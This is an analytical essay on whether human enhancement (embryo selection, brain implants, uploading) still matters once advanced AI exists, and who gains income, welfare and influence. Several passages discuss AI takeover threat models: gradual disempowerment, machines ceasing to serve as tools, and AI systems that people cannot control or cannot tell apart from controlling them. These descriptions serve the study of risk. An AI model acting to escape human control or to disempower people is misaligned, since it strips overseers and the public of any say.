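# Human enhancement alongside advanced AI: who gains, and whether the outcome is good

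## The question and where it came from

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities, for instance by choosing genes before birth or placing a device in the brain. People have argued for decades about what would happen if only some people had access to it. Artificial intelligence changes that argument, because an enhanced person would have to find a role among very capable machines as well as other people. One possible result is a partial gain, in which enhanced people do well and unenhanced people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have limited influence over what happens.

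In a hypothetical country of ten million people, machines do nearly all the work. Two hundred thousand people have enhancements, and they sit on the boards, courts and committees that direct the machines. One of the other 9.8 million is a former bus driver. She now receives a yearly payment that buys twice what her wages did, her doctors are better, and she sees more of her grandchildren. She still votes, and the unenhanced majority can be outvoted only if the country weights votes by ability or gives a vote to every copy of a person who can copy himself. But she is easier to ignore than to outvote, because Parliament chooses between plans that neither she nor her representative can follow. The enhanced minority and its machines write the plans, estimate their effects and carry them out. She and the other former drivers couldn't stop the buses by going on strike, because machines now drive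 them.

Her income has gone up, and her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, probably has too. Her influence, meaning her ability to change what happens in her own life or in collective decisions, has gone down, at least on the collective side. She can live where she likes, but she has no way to change the rule that sets her payment. A statistician who looked only at household income or a happiness survey would count her as a winner.

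Income, welfare and influence can separate in other ways. In *The rise of the useless class*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) thinks that technology will probably make it feasible to feed and support people who do no work, but that keeping them "occupied and content" will be harder. If that failed, they would have income without much welfare. Influence without income is common today, since a poor peasant's vote counts as much as a billionaire's, as Harari (2016) points out in an extract from his book *Homo Deus*. The same extract describes welfare without influence, in a world where algorithms know people better than they know themselves and make most of their important decisions, to everyone's delight. Harari says this would not necessarily be a bad world. Whether he is right depends on whether influence matters in itself or only for what it gets people, and moral theories disagree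 about that.

### What counts as advanced AI and as enhancement

Advanced AI means AI that does nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as unenhanced people. The AI need not be conscious, and the definition leaves open who owns it and who benefits from it. Driving a bus or laying bricks also takes machinery, so the imagined country has good robots as well as advanced AI.

Enhancement means using technology to give a person a lasting increase in ability. The mildest kind is genetic selection, in which a clinic creates several embryos, reads their genomes, and lets the parents choose which one to implant. Genetic editing, unlike selection, alters DNA. When parents use either technique on embryos, the benefit goes to people not yet born, so it can't enhance anyone who is already an adult when the technique arrives, however rich they are.

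Adults could use brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between the nervous system and a machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought it would be far harder to add such a channel to the brain without taking over an existing one. Harari separates medicine that brings the sick up to a norm from medicine that lifts the healthy above it, and an implant that restores a stroke patient's speech belongs with the first.

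The most radical kind is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of its best-known advocates, argues that consciousness probably comes from the way the brain arranges information, so a copy need not reproduce every protein molecule, much as a picture file looks the same from a disk or a flash drive. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of his latest book in The New Republic, notes that some theorists think a faithful copy would have to go down to the quantum level. However detailed the emulation is, it might still be a new person with old memories, in which case the original person would have a successor but would not have become more capable.

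Using an AI assistant is a borderline case of enhancement. Vinge counted something like it as an early form of amplification. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even an offline one, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed then. Press and Appearances quotes Ben Goertzel, the founder of the AI company SingularityNET, who says that the merger with machines is already happening "bit-by-bit". He says he would be heavily impaired without his glasses, as would his wife and children without their smartphones.

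The word "lasting" does not clearly exclude the assistant. Its help ends when the subscription does, but an implant also depends on its manufacturer, and an emulated person depends on whoever owns the computer. A better test is to compare the person and assistant together with the assistant alone. If the two together clearly do better, the person is contributing something and the assistant has extended it. With advanced AI, the assistant may do just as well alone. Its user then has very capable help, which can bring income and perhaps influence, but the user's own abilities are unchanged. An implant that merely relayed an AI system's answers would fail the same test. Vinge raised a similar concern in 1993, when he complained that decision-support programs tended to be "oracular" and asked for designs in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

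### Vinge, Kurzweil and Harari

Vinge wrote his essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Most people who discussed the prospect had an AI project in mind. Vinge described an alternative he called Intelligence Amplification, which would reach the same point through networks and ever closer links between people and computers. He thought this was very likely easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one.

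Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer path, and he reports with some regret that he could not show this. One of his informal reviewers objected that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed and added a reason: humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors. Those who stayed as they were could look forward to "benign treatment", perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", but they would have no real influence.

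Vinge did not assume that machine intelligence had to come first. If it does, enhanced people will not be the most capable minds, and it is much less obvious why they would form the elite. His reviewer's worry is justified only if enhancement still adds something once advanced AI exists.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that by the end of the twenty-first century most people would have neural implants, and that those without them would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues with those who do". The Nature Institute's review *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* lists the sentence among extrapolations that Kurzweil carries as far as his imagination allows, and he does not derive the forecast. The book does give it context, in a closing conversation between Kurzweil and a woman living in 2099. She tells him that anyone doing serious work has crossed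 over to the enhanced side, that most art is now beyond an unenhanced audience, and that the law protects the unenhanced and obliges everyone else to respect them. She adds that the unenhanced have become hard to find, since nearly everybody has crossed over, though at least one group has refused on principle.

A state can easily exempt a small community of people who refuse enhancement. The situation is different if most of the population is unenhanced because they could not pay. That is closer to what the computer scientist Jaron Lanier feared when he called it "terrifying" that the rich might get opportunities closed to others. Kurzweil takes up that fear in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge. By *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he was treating inequality as temporary, arguing that technology eventually spreads to everyone, as the smartphone did. The reviewer at The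 New Republic objects that Kurzweil hardly considers whether the states and rich individuals who pay for copying brains might use the results to entrench their own power. That objection seems right, and the smartphone example does not answer it. Billions of people got smartphones within a few years, which bears on their income and perhaps their welfare, but they gained almost no power over the companies behind them.

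In Harari's version the unenhanced are the majority. He begins with separate threats to liberalism. In one, humans lose all their economic and military value. In another, a small elite of upgraded humans remains indispensable and keeps making many of the most important decisions, because the algorithms can neither understand nor manage its members, while most people sink into a lower caste under both the algorithms and the elite. He combines the two threats at the end of the *Homo Deus* extract, and more explicitly in his article *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, where biotechnology and AI together split humankind into a few "superhumans" and a huge "useless" underclass. By "useless" he means of no use to the economy or the army, and unemployable as well as unemployed. His figures are weak support for this. They come from a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael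 Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk from computers within about twenty years, which is a judgement about which jobs machines might take over, not a count of people nobody could employ.

His account of how people lose influence is stronger and does not depend on that number. Thousands of British truck, taxi and bus drivers each hold a small share of the transport market. They can form a union and, if a government angers them, shut the transport system down. Once every vehicle drives itself and one corporation controls the algorithm, that power passes to the corporation's few owners. The state then has less reason to spend on the drivers' health and schooling, and their future depends on the goodwill of an elite, which might last for decades and then disappear in a crisis.

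Harari uses the same reasoning to dispute the common assurance that enhancement will spread as vaccines and antibiotics did. He argues that twentieth-century governments wanted millions of healthy soldiers and workers, but that elites who need neither may prefer "upgrading a handful of superhumans beyond the norm", in the English wording quoted in The Long and Short's *Superhuman after all*. He also thinks that improving the healthy is inherently elitist, because its buyers want an advantage over other people.

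Times Higher Education's reviewer replies to *Homo Deus* that technology has always reached people unequally, and that Harari describes an old pattern on a larger scale. This is a fair point about access, and the reviewer gives the grim example of HIV, fatal in Africa and manageable in the West. But it doesn't address the claim that elites would stop needing everyone else, which would be new. That claim is incomplete too, because rich countries already spend heavily on retired people, who neither fight nor work. Retired people do vote, and younger people expect to grow old. So usefulness to the elite cannot be the only thing that keeps a welfare state going, though nobody has seen one run for long when almost the whole population neither fights nor works.

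### Three neighbouring outcomes

In one alternative, everyone is enhanced. Kurzweil writes that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045", and if "we" covers everybody, no unenhanced people remain to lose influence. But this case is not sharply distinct from one in which only some people are enhanced. Harari expects that any upgrade cheap enough for everyone will become the new baseline, and that the next generation of treatments will be designed to exceed it. People with basic implants could then be in much the same position relative to people with excellent ones as the bus driver is relative to her committees.

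It may also be that no one is enhanced, because the techniques fail, societies forbid them, or people find them pointless beside AI. Kurzweil's *Our Concept of Ourselves* described a world run quietly and efficiently by "exceedingly expert systems", with machines producing abundant wealth. Even if that wealth were shared very unequally, people would not differ in what they can understand, so a few could not claim to decide for the rest on the ground that they understand more.

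The third alternative is AI in control of everyone, enhanced people included. Harari treats it as a later stage of a process in which authority passes first from the masses to the elite that owns the algorithms, and then, once AI is cleverer than the elite, from humans altogether. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Such control might come suddenly or through gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop depending on people. Outsiders could easily mistake the gradual form for a partial gain, because enhanced people would still hold the offices and sign the plans, even though they could no longer effectively reject one.

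A partial gain therefore requires that AI leaves people alive and provided for, that enhancement is worth having alongside it, that something keeps most people from getting enhanced, and that the enhanced actually direct events. How likely is that division to arise? If it did, and the bus driver were richer than ever but no longer able to stop a bus, would that be good?

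## What enhancement can add once AI is ahead

Whether enhancement is still worth having alongside advanced AI depends on how much each technique adds to a person and how soon anyone benefits. Parents can buy embryo selection today, but it adds little. Nobody knows how to upload a mind, though doing so might add a great deal.

### Embryo selection

Clinics rank the embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by a polygenic score, a sum over many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly earlier studies linked it with a trait such as intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation. They are choosing among children they could have had anyway, so the method can use only the differences between siblings.

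In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom simulated embryo selection by ten million couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average of 11.5 IQ points more than choosing one at random. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points in genetic potential among sibling embryos, which is what textbook theory implies if genes explain half the variation in IQ. They also assumed that parents could rank the embryos without error, which no real genetic score comes close to allowing. Even so, they expected the effects over the next 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

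In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by selecting embryos with the polygenic scores available in 2019. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, treated each pair as a couple, and simulated their embryos using a standard model of inheritance. The score they used explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. The top-scoring embryo of ten had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average of its batch. With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

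Their formula explains most of the difference from the 2014 result. The average gain is roughly

0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

where σ is the trait's standard deviation (15 points for IQ), r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and n is the number of embryos. Extra embryos help very little, since going from ten to a thousand multiplies the gain by only about 1.7. Better scores help more. Because r is the square root of the share of variation that the score explains, a score that explains four times as much doubles the gain. A perfect genetic score, if genes explain half the variation, would explain nearly twelve times as much as the 2019 score did. That would raise 3 points to about 10.

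Scores have improved since 2019. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that sells embryo screening, released a new set of models and advertised a gain of 14 IQ points. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), that is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who skip the test get a random embryo, which will rarely be the lowest-scoring one, so the gain over an average embryo is a better measure. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's own white paper puts this gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The company says its score explains about 19 percent of the variation in ability between siblings, 4.4 times the 2019 share. Because the gain rises with the square root of that share, it should be about 2.1 times as large as in 2019, or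 a little over 6 points, which makes the 7-point figure believable if the 19 percent is correct.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay written before these models came out, takes 14 percent as the most that any score of this kind could explain within families, which is less than Nucleus's 19 percent. That limit would cap the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, and the essay notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. Nucleus's figure is above the limit at least partly because the company corrects for the unreliability of its test, a short set of verbal and numerical questions from the UK Biobank study. Researchers have put that test's reliability near 0.6, and the same correction would raise the 14 percent to about 23 percent. Both figures could therefore be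 right, but the 19 percent depends on the correction.

As a rough check, an academic polygenic score in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) explained 12 percent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25, which implies a gain of about 5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The real gain may be smaller, because scores usually distinguish siblings less well than strangers. Five to seven points from ten embryos seems a fair summary, with perhaps four or five points from five embryos. Seven points would take an average child to about the 68th percentile.

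Advertising regulators and fertility doctors are both dissatisfied with the evidence for polygenic embryo screening. Freedom Bunker reports that the US advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and that the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

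The average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues worked through an optimistic case, in which the score explains 15 percent of the variation and parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 percent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below the population average. The same research group reports in Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* that in real families with about ten children each, the child with the top score for height became the tallest only a quarter of the time. Older mothers have fewer viable embryos, scores work considerably worse for people of non-European ancestry, and parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each. Selecting for several traits will be common. The customer whom CBS News interviewed in *A fertility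 start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, for example, had her embryos screened by Nucleus mainly because she wanted a healthy baby.

Then the child has to grow up. The academic score barely predicted ability at age four and predicted it best at 25, so parents who select an embryo in late 2026 would see most of the benefit around 2050.

A more powerful version would repeat the selection in the laboratory. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and select again, completing several generations in a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, which for IQ would mean 30 points or more. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm from stem cells. Overcoming it would turn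 the modest gains from embryo selection into drastic ones, as Shulman and Bostrom also thought, but the first person to benefit would still have to grow up from infancy.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Surgeons can put implants into adults, so there is no need to wait for a child to grow up. Electrodes in or on the brain pick up the activity of nerve cells, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movement or word.

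Only a small number of patients receive implants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that it had 21 participants in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Its first patient, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, moved a cursor at about 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using an ordinary mouse. Speech implants are faster. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a man whose implant got more than 97 percent of words right at around 32 words a minute.

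These are wonderful results for people who could barely communicate, but they would be slower than talking for a healthy person, because ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Vinge's modest channel of 100 bits per second is still about ten times faster than the cursor.

Engineers will surely build brain interfaces with more electrodes and faster connections, but it isn't clear that the connection limits a healthy person's output. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), reviewed tasks from typing to speed-solving a Rubik's cube and estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in vastly more. If the slow step is deciding what to say, a faster way of saying it adds almost nothing. A cognitive enhancement would have to improve memory or reasoning inside the brain, and no trial has shown a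 lasting improvement of that kind in healthy people. Nobody can yet say how large such an improvement might be or when it might arrive.

### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, image it finely enough to trace every connection, work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. Emulation could bring far larger gains than the other routes. An emulation could run faster than the original brain if the hardware allowed it, and its owner could copy it, which would also have economic effects.

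No laboratory has yet demonstrated an emulated animal that behaves like the original. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but simulations still reproduce only parts of its movement. The map shows which cells connect, but not how strong most connections are, whether they excite or inhibit, or how they change as the worm learns.

The fruit fly is the most impressive case so far. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a simplified model of the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and make the fly extend its proboscis to feed. But the model treats nearly all neurons as identical simple units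 and does not learn, so it couldn't carry over what a particular fly had experienced. An upload would have to carry over a person's experiences to preserve that person.

The other problem for emulation is the size of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain, which contains about half a billion connections. A human brain is more than a million cubic millimetres. Harvard and Google researchers published images of one cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, and they take up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, the images alone for a whole brain would take up well over a billion terabytes. Imaging costs are falling, but any date for a human emulation is a guess, and the 2030s look very early.

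### How fast AI is moving

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, succeeds half the time on tasks about an hour long. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything beyond that reliably. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in the same month that this kind of time horizon was doubling about every four months.

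At that pace, AI's time horizon doubles twice during one pregnancy. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and success on them doesn't translate directly to running a hospital or a ministry. The trend could also slow, but even at a tenth of the speed, the horizon would double six times by the time a child turned twenty. A person born from an embryo chosen for its genes in 2026 will almost certainly enter the job market long after AI has changed it, and perhaps after AI has taken over most of it.

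### When the person is the bottleneck

Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system can do 90 hours of that work 100 times faster, in 54 minutes. The person still spends 10 hours on the rest, so the pair finishes in 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than the person alone.

If enhancement doubles the person's speed, the pair needs 5.9 hours and is about 17 times faster. An enhanced worker with AI therefore gets nearly twice as much done as an unenhanced worker with the same AI. But if the AI can also do the person's part at its usual speed, it finishes the whole task alone in one hour, 100 times faster, and an employer who cared only about speed would hire neither worker.

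Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how fast the pair works with people of different speeds, and when the person's part of the task shrinks from 10 percent to 1 percent.

| Person's speed | Pair's speed if the person does 10% | Pair's speed if the person does 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unenhanced) | 9 | 50 |
| 2 | 17 | 67 |
| 10 | 53 | 92 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To keep up with AI working alone, the person has to be as fast as the AI. Embryo selection will not achieve this, since a gain of seven IQ points is far less than even a doubling of speed. Present implants would slow a healthy person down. Only an emulation could plausibly reach the bottom row, and the AI would probably be faster by then. Doubling the person's speed also matters less as AI takes over more of the task. It raises the pair's output by 85 percent when the person does a tenth of the work, and by about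 a third when the person does a hundredth.

All this assumes that AI can do the person's part. If it can't, AI can't be used alone, and the result reverses. The person's 10 hours are then more than nine-tenths of the total time. Even an infinitely fast AI system could not make the pair more than 10 times faster than the person alone, but making the person twice as fast would nearly double what the pair gets done. Enhancement would then become more valuable as AI improved, until AI could do the person's part too.

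By definition, there is little that advanced AI can't do. Some of the exceptions would come from what other people want or require. A state may require a human judge to sign criminal sentences, and patients may want a person to tell them bad news. Enhancement could help the judge get through more cases, even if she were still worse than AI at law. Patients who want a human might even prefer an unenhanced one.

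Chess suggests that human help can improve an AI's work, but only for a time. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs had become very good at deciding which engine to trust and when to look deeper. Today's engines gain little or nothing from such help, and a player who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Human help may stay useful for longer in law and medicine, which have no fixed rules or clear final score, but it seems unwise to plan on several decades.

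### Enhancing people before building advanced AI

If enhancement is weak compared with advanced AI, one response is to enhance people before that AI is built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI goals that are safe for people, and that building one with present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt and suggest using the time to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that those people could solve the problem. The Berkeley Genomics Project promotes the genetic enhancement of future children partly for the same reason.

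The argument is stronger than the bottleneck example suggests, because enhanced people would not have to compete with advanced AI, which would not exist yet. They would only have to be better than today's researchers at one difficult problem and at noticing when a proposed solution is wrong. A few hundred of them might be enough, so the technique would not have to reach the whole population.

Time is the most serious difficulty. Five or seven extra IQ points won't change the course of a field, so the plan needs iterated selection or something equally strong. That requires a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the resulting children would then have to grow up and be educated. Governments would have to maintain the halt until around 2050 or later, against everyone who expected to profit from breaking it. Editing the genes of living adults would be quicker, but nobody has a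 safe way to make hundreds of precise changes in billions of brain cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan depends on a halt. Without one, it could backfire, since gifted young people might take jobs that speed up AI.

Vinge's worry about what amplified people would want also applies here. If a halt ended with a few hundred enhanced researchers deciding what the machines would be built to value, it would create much the same elite that his reviewer feared. If the researchers succeeded, everyone might survive and be better off, but the unenhanced would have had no say in that decision.

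### Merging with AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes instead in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people become part of the machines' thinking. He thinks that people who merely live alongside superintelligent machines are likely to end up as pets, even if the machines are kind. People would start with tools that respond in seconds instead of hours, so that a person can guide the work throughout. Brain-computer interfaces would make that exchange much faster, and uploading minds to computers might eventually follow. He argues that at each stage people would have less reason to hand over the planning to AI, so AI would have fewer chances to pursue aims of its own.

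The main objection is that the person becomes a bottleneck. An AI system that has to consult a person many times a second runs at close to the person's speed, so a rival who removes the person goes faster. Merged people would therefore remain competitive only if the law or an agreement held back systems without people in them, or if the human part grew fast enough to keep up. In the second case, less and less of the combined mind would be the original person. Buterin's proposal reasonably describes how people could stay involved, but it doesn't explain why competitors wouldn't remove them.

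*Stages of Survival*, an essay on how people might keep or lose control of AI, allows for a smaller role. It describes a world in which people control some AI systems but not others. To stop the uncontrolled ones from growing, governments could tax them, cut them off from resources, or strengthen the human side, possibly with uploads. Enhanced people would then only have to add to an advantage the human side already had, not outperform AI. But the essay also warns that it may be hard to tell whether a person controls an AI system or the system controls the person. An implant that carries thoughts in both directions would make that even harder, perhaps most of all for the person who has it.

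### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose strong enhancement came a generation before advanced AI. Enhanced people would have scarce abilities that employers wanted, so they would earn more and rise to senior posts, as very able people do now. When advanced AI arrived, they would be well placed to own it and write its rules. Whether someone was enhanced would have depended on whether their parents had access to a clinic thirty years earlier, so widening that access would have changed the outcome.

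If AI comes first, human ability no longer earns much, and income and influence go to those who own or direct the machines. They may still buy enhancement to live longer, understand more, or distinguish themselves from everyone else, but mostly their power would lead to their enhancement rather than result from it. Free embryo selection for every family would do little to change who has income and influence. AI might also speed up enhancement research, so that uploads and useful implants arrived much sooner and perhaps cheaply, but it couldn't do much to shorten the time children born through embryo selection take to grow up.

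Enhancement would help most during the period when AI does most of a task but still needs a person for the rest. That period may already have begun, but children from screened embryos are at most a few years old, implants don't yet help healthy people, and uploads don't exist. So those who gain from this period will mostly be unenhanced people who are good at directing AI, and the owners of the AI.

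Advanced AI is therefore more likely to come first, which casts doubt on the imagined country where two hundred thousand enhanced people direct the machines. If each of them had gained seven IQ points, they still couldn't follow a plan written by advanced AI, and neither could the bus driver's representative, so AI would really control everyone. To understand the plans and be able to reject them, the enhanced would need a very large enhancement, on the scale of iterated selection or uploading, and they would need it before they lost the habit of rejecting plans.

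## Who gets enhanced and who does not

If a strong enhancement did arrive, most people would go without it at first, for different reasons. Suppose the imagined country has a powerful technique for enhancing embryos and a useful brain implant that works only in people under thirty. The former bus driver is 58, so neither can help her. Her daughter is 27 and wants the implant but can't afford it. The daughter's neighbour, also 27, can afford it but has refused because he doesn't want a company's device in his head.

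### Refusal, exclusion and impossibility

The daughter has the most familiar complaint, about distribution. Other people have something that would help her, and she lacks it only because she can't afford it. If a law kept it from her instead, her complaint would depend on the law. A ban that applied to everyone would leave her in the same position as other people, at least until richer people went abroad for the operation. A rule that reserved implants for senior officials would be much harder to defend.

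The neighbour can't complain that he lacks an implant he turned down, but he can complain about the consequences other people attach to his refusal. He might accept that some careers are closed to him and still object if the tax office dealt only with people who have implants. Similarly, someone who chooses not to drive has no right to a job in every village, but she can reasonably object if the city removes the pavements.

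Nobody is withholding anything from the bus driver, so fairer access would not help her. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, 2009) describes a hypothetical case much like hers, in which enhanced people develop a new and very productive way of working together that others can't join, or can join only with minimal competence. The unenhanced would then be "the newly disabled". American law requires public buildings to accommodate people with disabilities, for instance with ramps. A wheelchair user can object to the courthouse steps even if no doctor could help her walk, and even if she is comfortably off. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane think that people excluded for lack of an enhancement would have the same kind of claim. That seems right, but it is hard to say what accommodation would work for the bus driver. An AI system that explained each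 plan in plain language might come closest, though she would have to trust the explanation.

These reasons can change from one generation to the next. If the neighbour and his wife also decline the embryo technique, their child will grow up unable to have what they refused. The child's complaint will resemble the bus driver's, but the child can also blame the parents.

Some of these complaints are weaker if people can still choose enhancement later. The neighbour would have little to object to if he could change his mind at any age on the same terms. The daughter's complaint also shrinks if the price is falling and she will soon be able to pay, although by then enhanced colleagues may hold the jobs she wanted. Her mother gains nothing unless someone invents a technique for older adults.

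The option also has to stay open, and in this example it closes at thirty, though it might close much earlier. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), Robert Sparrow points out that audiologists recommend cochlear implants as early as possible for children born deaf, because the brain has to learn to interpret the signals. If cognitive implants work the same way, the option will close before the person is old enough to decide.

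The bus driver's situation would be by far the most common with embryo techniques. A country of ten million people might have 100,000 births a year. Even if every child born from tomorrow were enhanced for free, enhanced people would take about fifty years to make up half the population. If only one in twenty were enhanced, the country would need forty years to reach the two hundred thousand enhanced people of the example, and the youngest would be babies. Most public argument is about whether people can afford enhancement, but with embryo techniques the question is whether they can afford it for their children.

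### Prices and rules today

Embryo screening in the United States costs between a few thousand dollars and $50,000, the top of the range given in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Nucleus Genomics launched its service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Orchid Health, which screens for disease but not intelligence, charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for five.

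Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, sells one of the most expensive tests, which looks for rare mutations linked to autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability. Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a Bulgarian article based on a New York Post report, gives the price as $25,000 for one batch of embryos, or $50,000 for several batches over five years. It also reports that a Herasight statistician and his wife used the test on their two viable embryos and chose the one with the lower risk score.

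These prices exclude IVF. Live Science (2026) argues that most Americans can't afford embryo selection, noting that a single IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars and that Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover it. A couple who already need IVF pay extra only for the test. A fertile couple have to pay for the whole procedure, and the woman has to go through hormone injections and an operation to collect her eggs. Reading a genome has become thousands of times cheaper since 2001, but IVF still depends on drugs, operating rooms and skilled staff. Embryo selection will therefore probably spread more slowly than smartphones did, even if the test becomes free. NPR reports that the companies have so far served hundreds of prospective parents and helped produce dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

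No federal law in the United States stops parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, and they may not select by polygenic score. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients had got round this by asking their clinics for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight. Germany is stricter, allowing genetic testing of embryos only when there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth, and requiring an ethics committee to approve each case.

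A healthy person can't yet buy a cognitive implant anywhere. Patients in Neuralink's trials don't pay for their implants, but Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company's forecasts for investors assumed it would receive about $50,000 per operation. In the same year, the Chinese province of Hubei set a regulated surgical fee of 6,552 yuan, about $900, for implanting a brain-computer interface. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that government price-setting could matter as much as technical progress. Healthy people may also get implants that were approved for patients. Once American regulators approve a device for one group, doctors can generally use it for others, much as some already prescribe stimulants to people without a disorder.

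### Risk, upgrades and inheritance

Early users take risks that later users avoid. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that parents selecting for one trait might unknowingly also select for a disease. The bioethicist James Tabery worries about children whose parents paid for intelligence and feel cheated when the child gets a bad school report. The first enhanced people could end up worse off than those who waited, so early access won't necessarily produce an elite.

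Early users of an enhancement can also put others at risk, as happened with smallpox inoculation, which meant deliberately giving someone a mild case of the disease. Bognar (2012) observes in *Enhancement and Equality* that people in the eighteenth century could have regarded inoculation as an enhancement as easily as a cure. It killed perhaps one person in fifty, far fewer than natural smallpox did, but patients were temporarily infectious, so a family that paid for it could endanger neighbours who had not. Vaccination with cowpox later removed most of that danger and eventually protected even people who were never vaccinated.

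Upgrades are a separate cost. Sparrow notes that in consumer electronics, the price of a given feature usually falls, but the price of the newest model stays about the same. Someone who spends all their savings on one excellent implant may never be able to afford an upgrade. They could even end up worse off than an unenhanced person. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and who is left illiterate when the manufacturer goes out of business.

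Embryo selection needs no maintenance, and its effects pass to descendants, though they fade. If it gives a girl 6 extra IQ points and she has children with a man whose parents did not select, those children can expect to keep about 3 of the points, and her grandchildren 1.5. If his parents selected too, the children keep about 6, and selecting again adds nearly 6 more. A family that selected in every generation, and had children only with similar families, might be 20 points ahead after four generations. That would take about a century, and invested money can grow much faster.

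### Does a useful enhancement help those without it?

Buchanan argues that the enhancements most likely to become widespread will make people more productive. Their gains need not come at anyone else's expense, and the state would have a reason to promote such enhancements, just as it promotes education. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he compares them to computers and literacy. If only one person could read, she would have some advantages, but her world would be much poorer than one with billions of readers. Early users would therefore want others to catch up.

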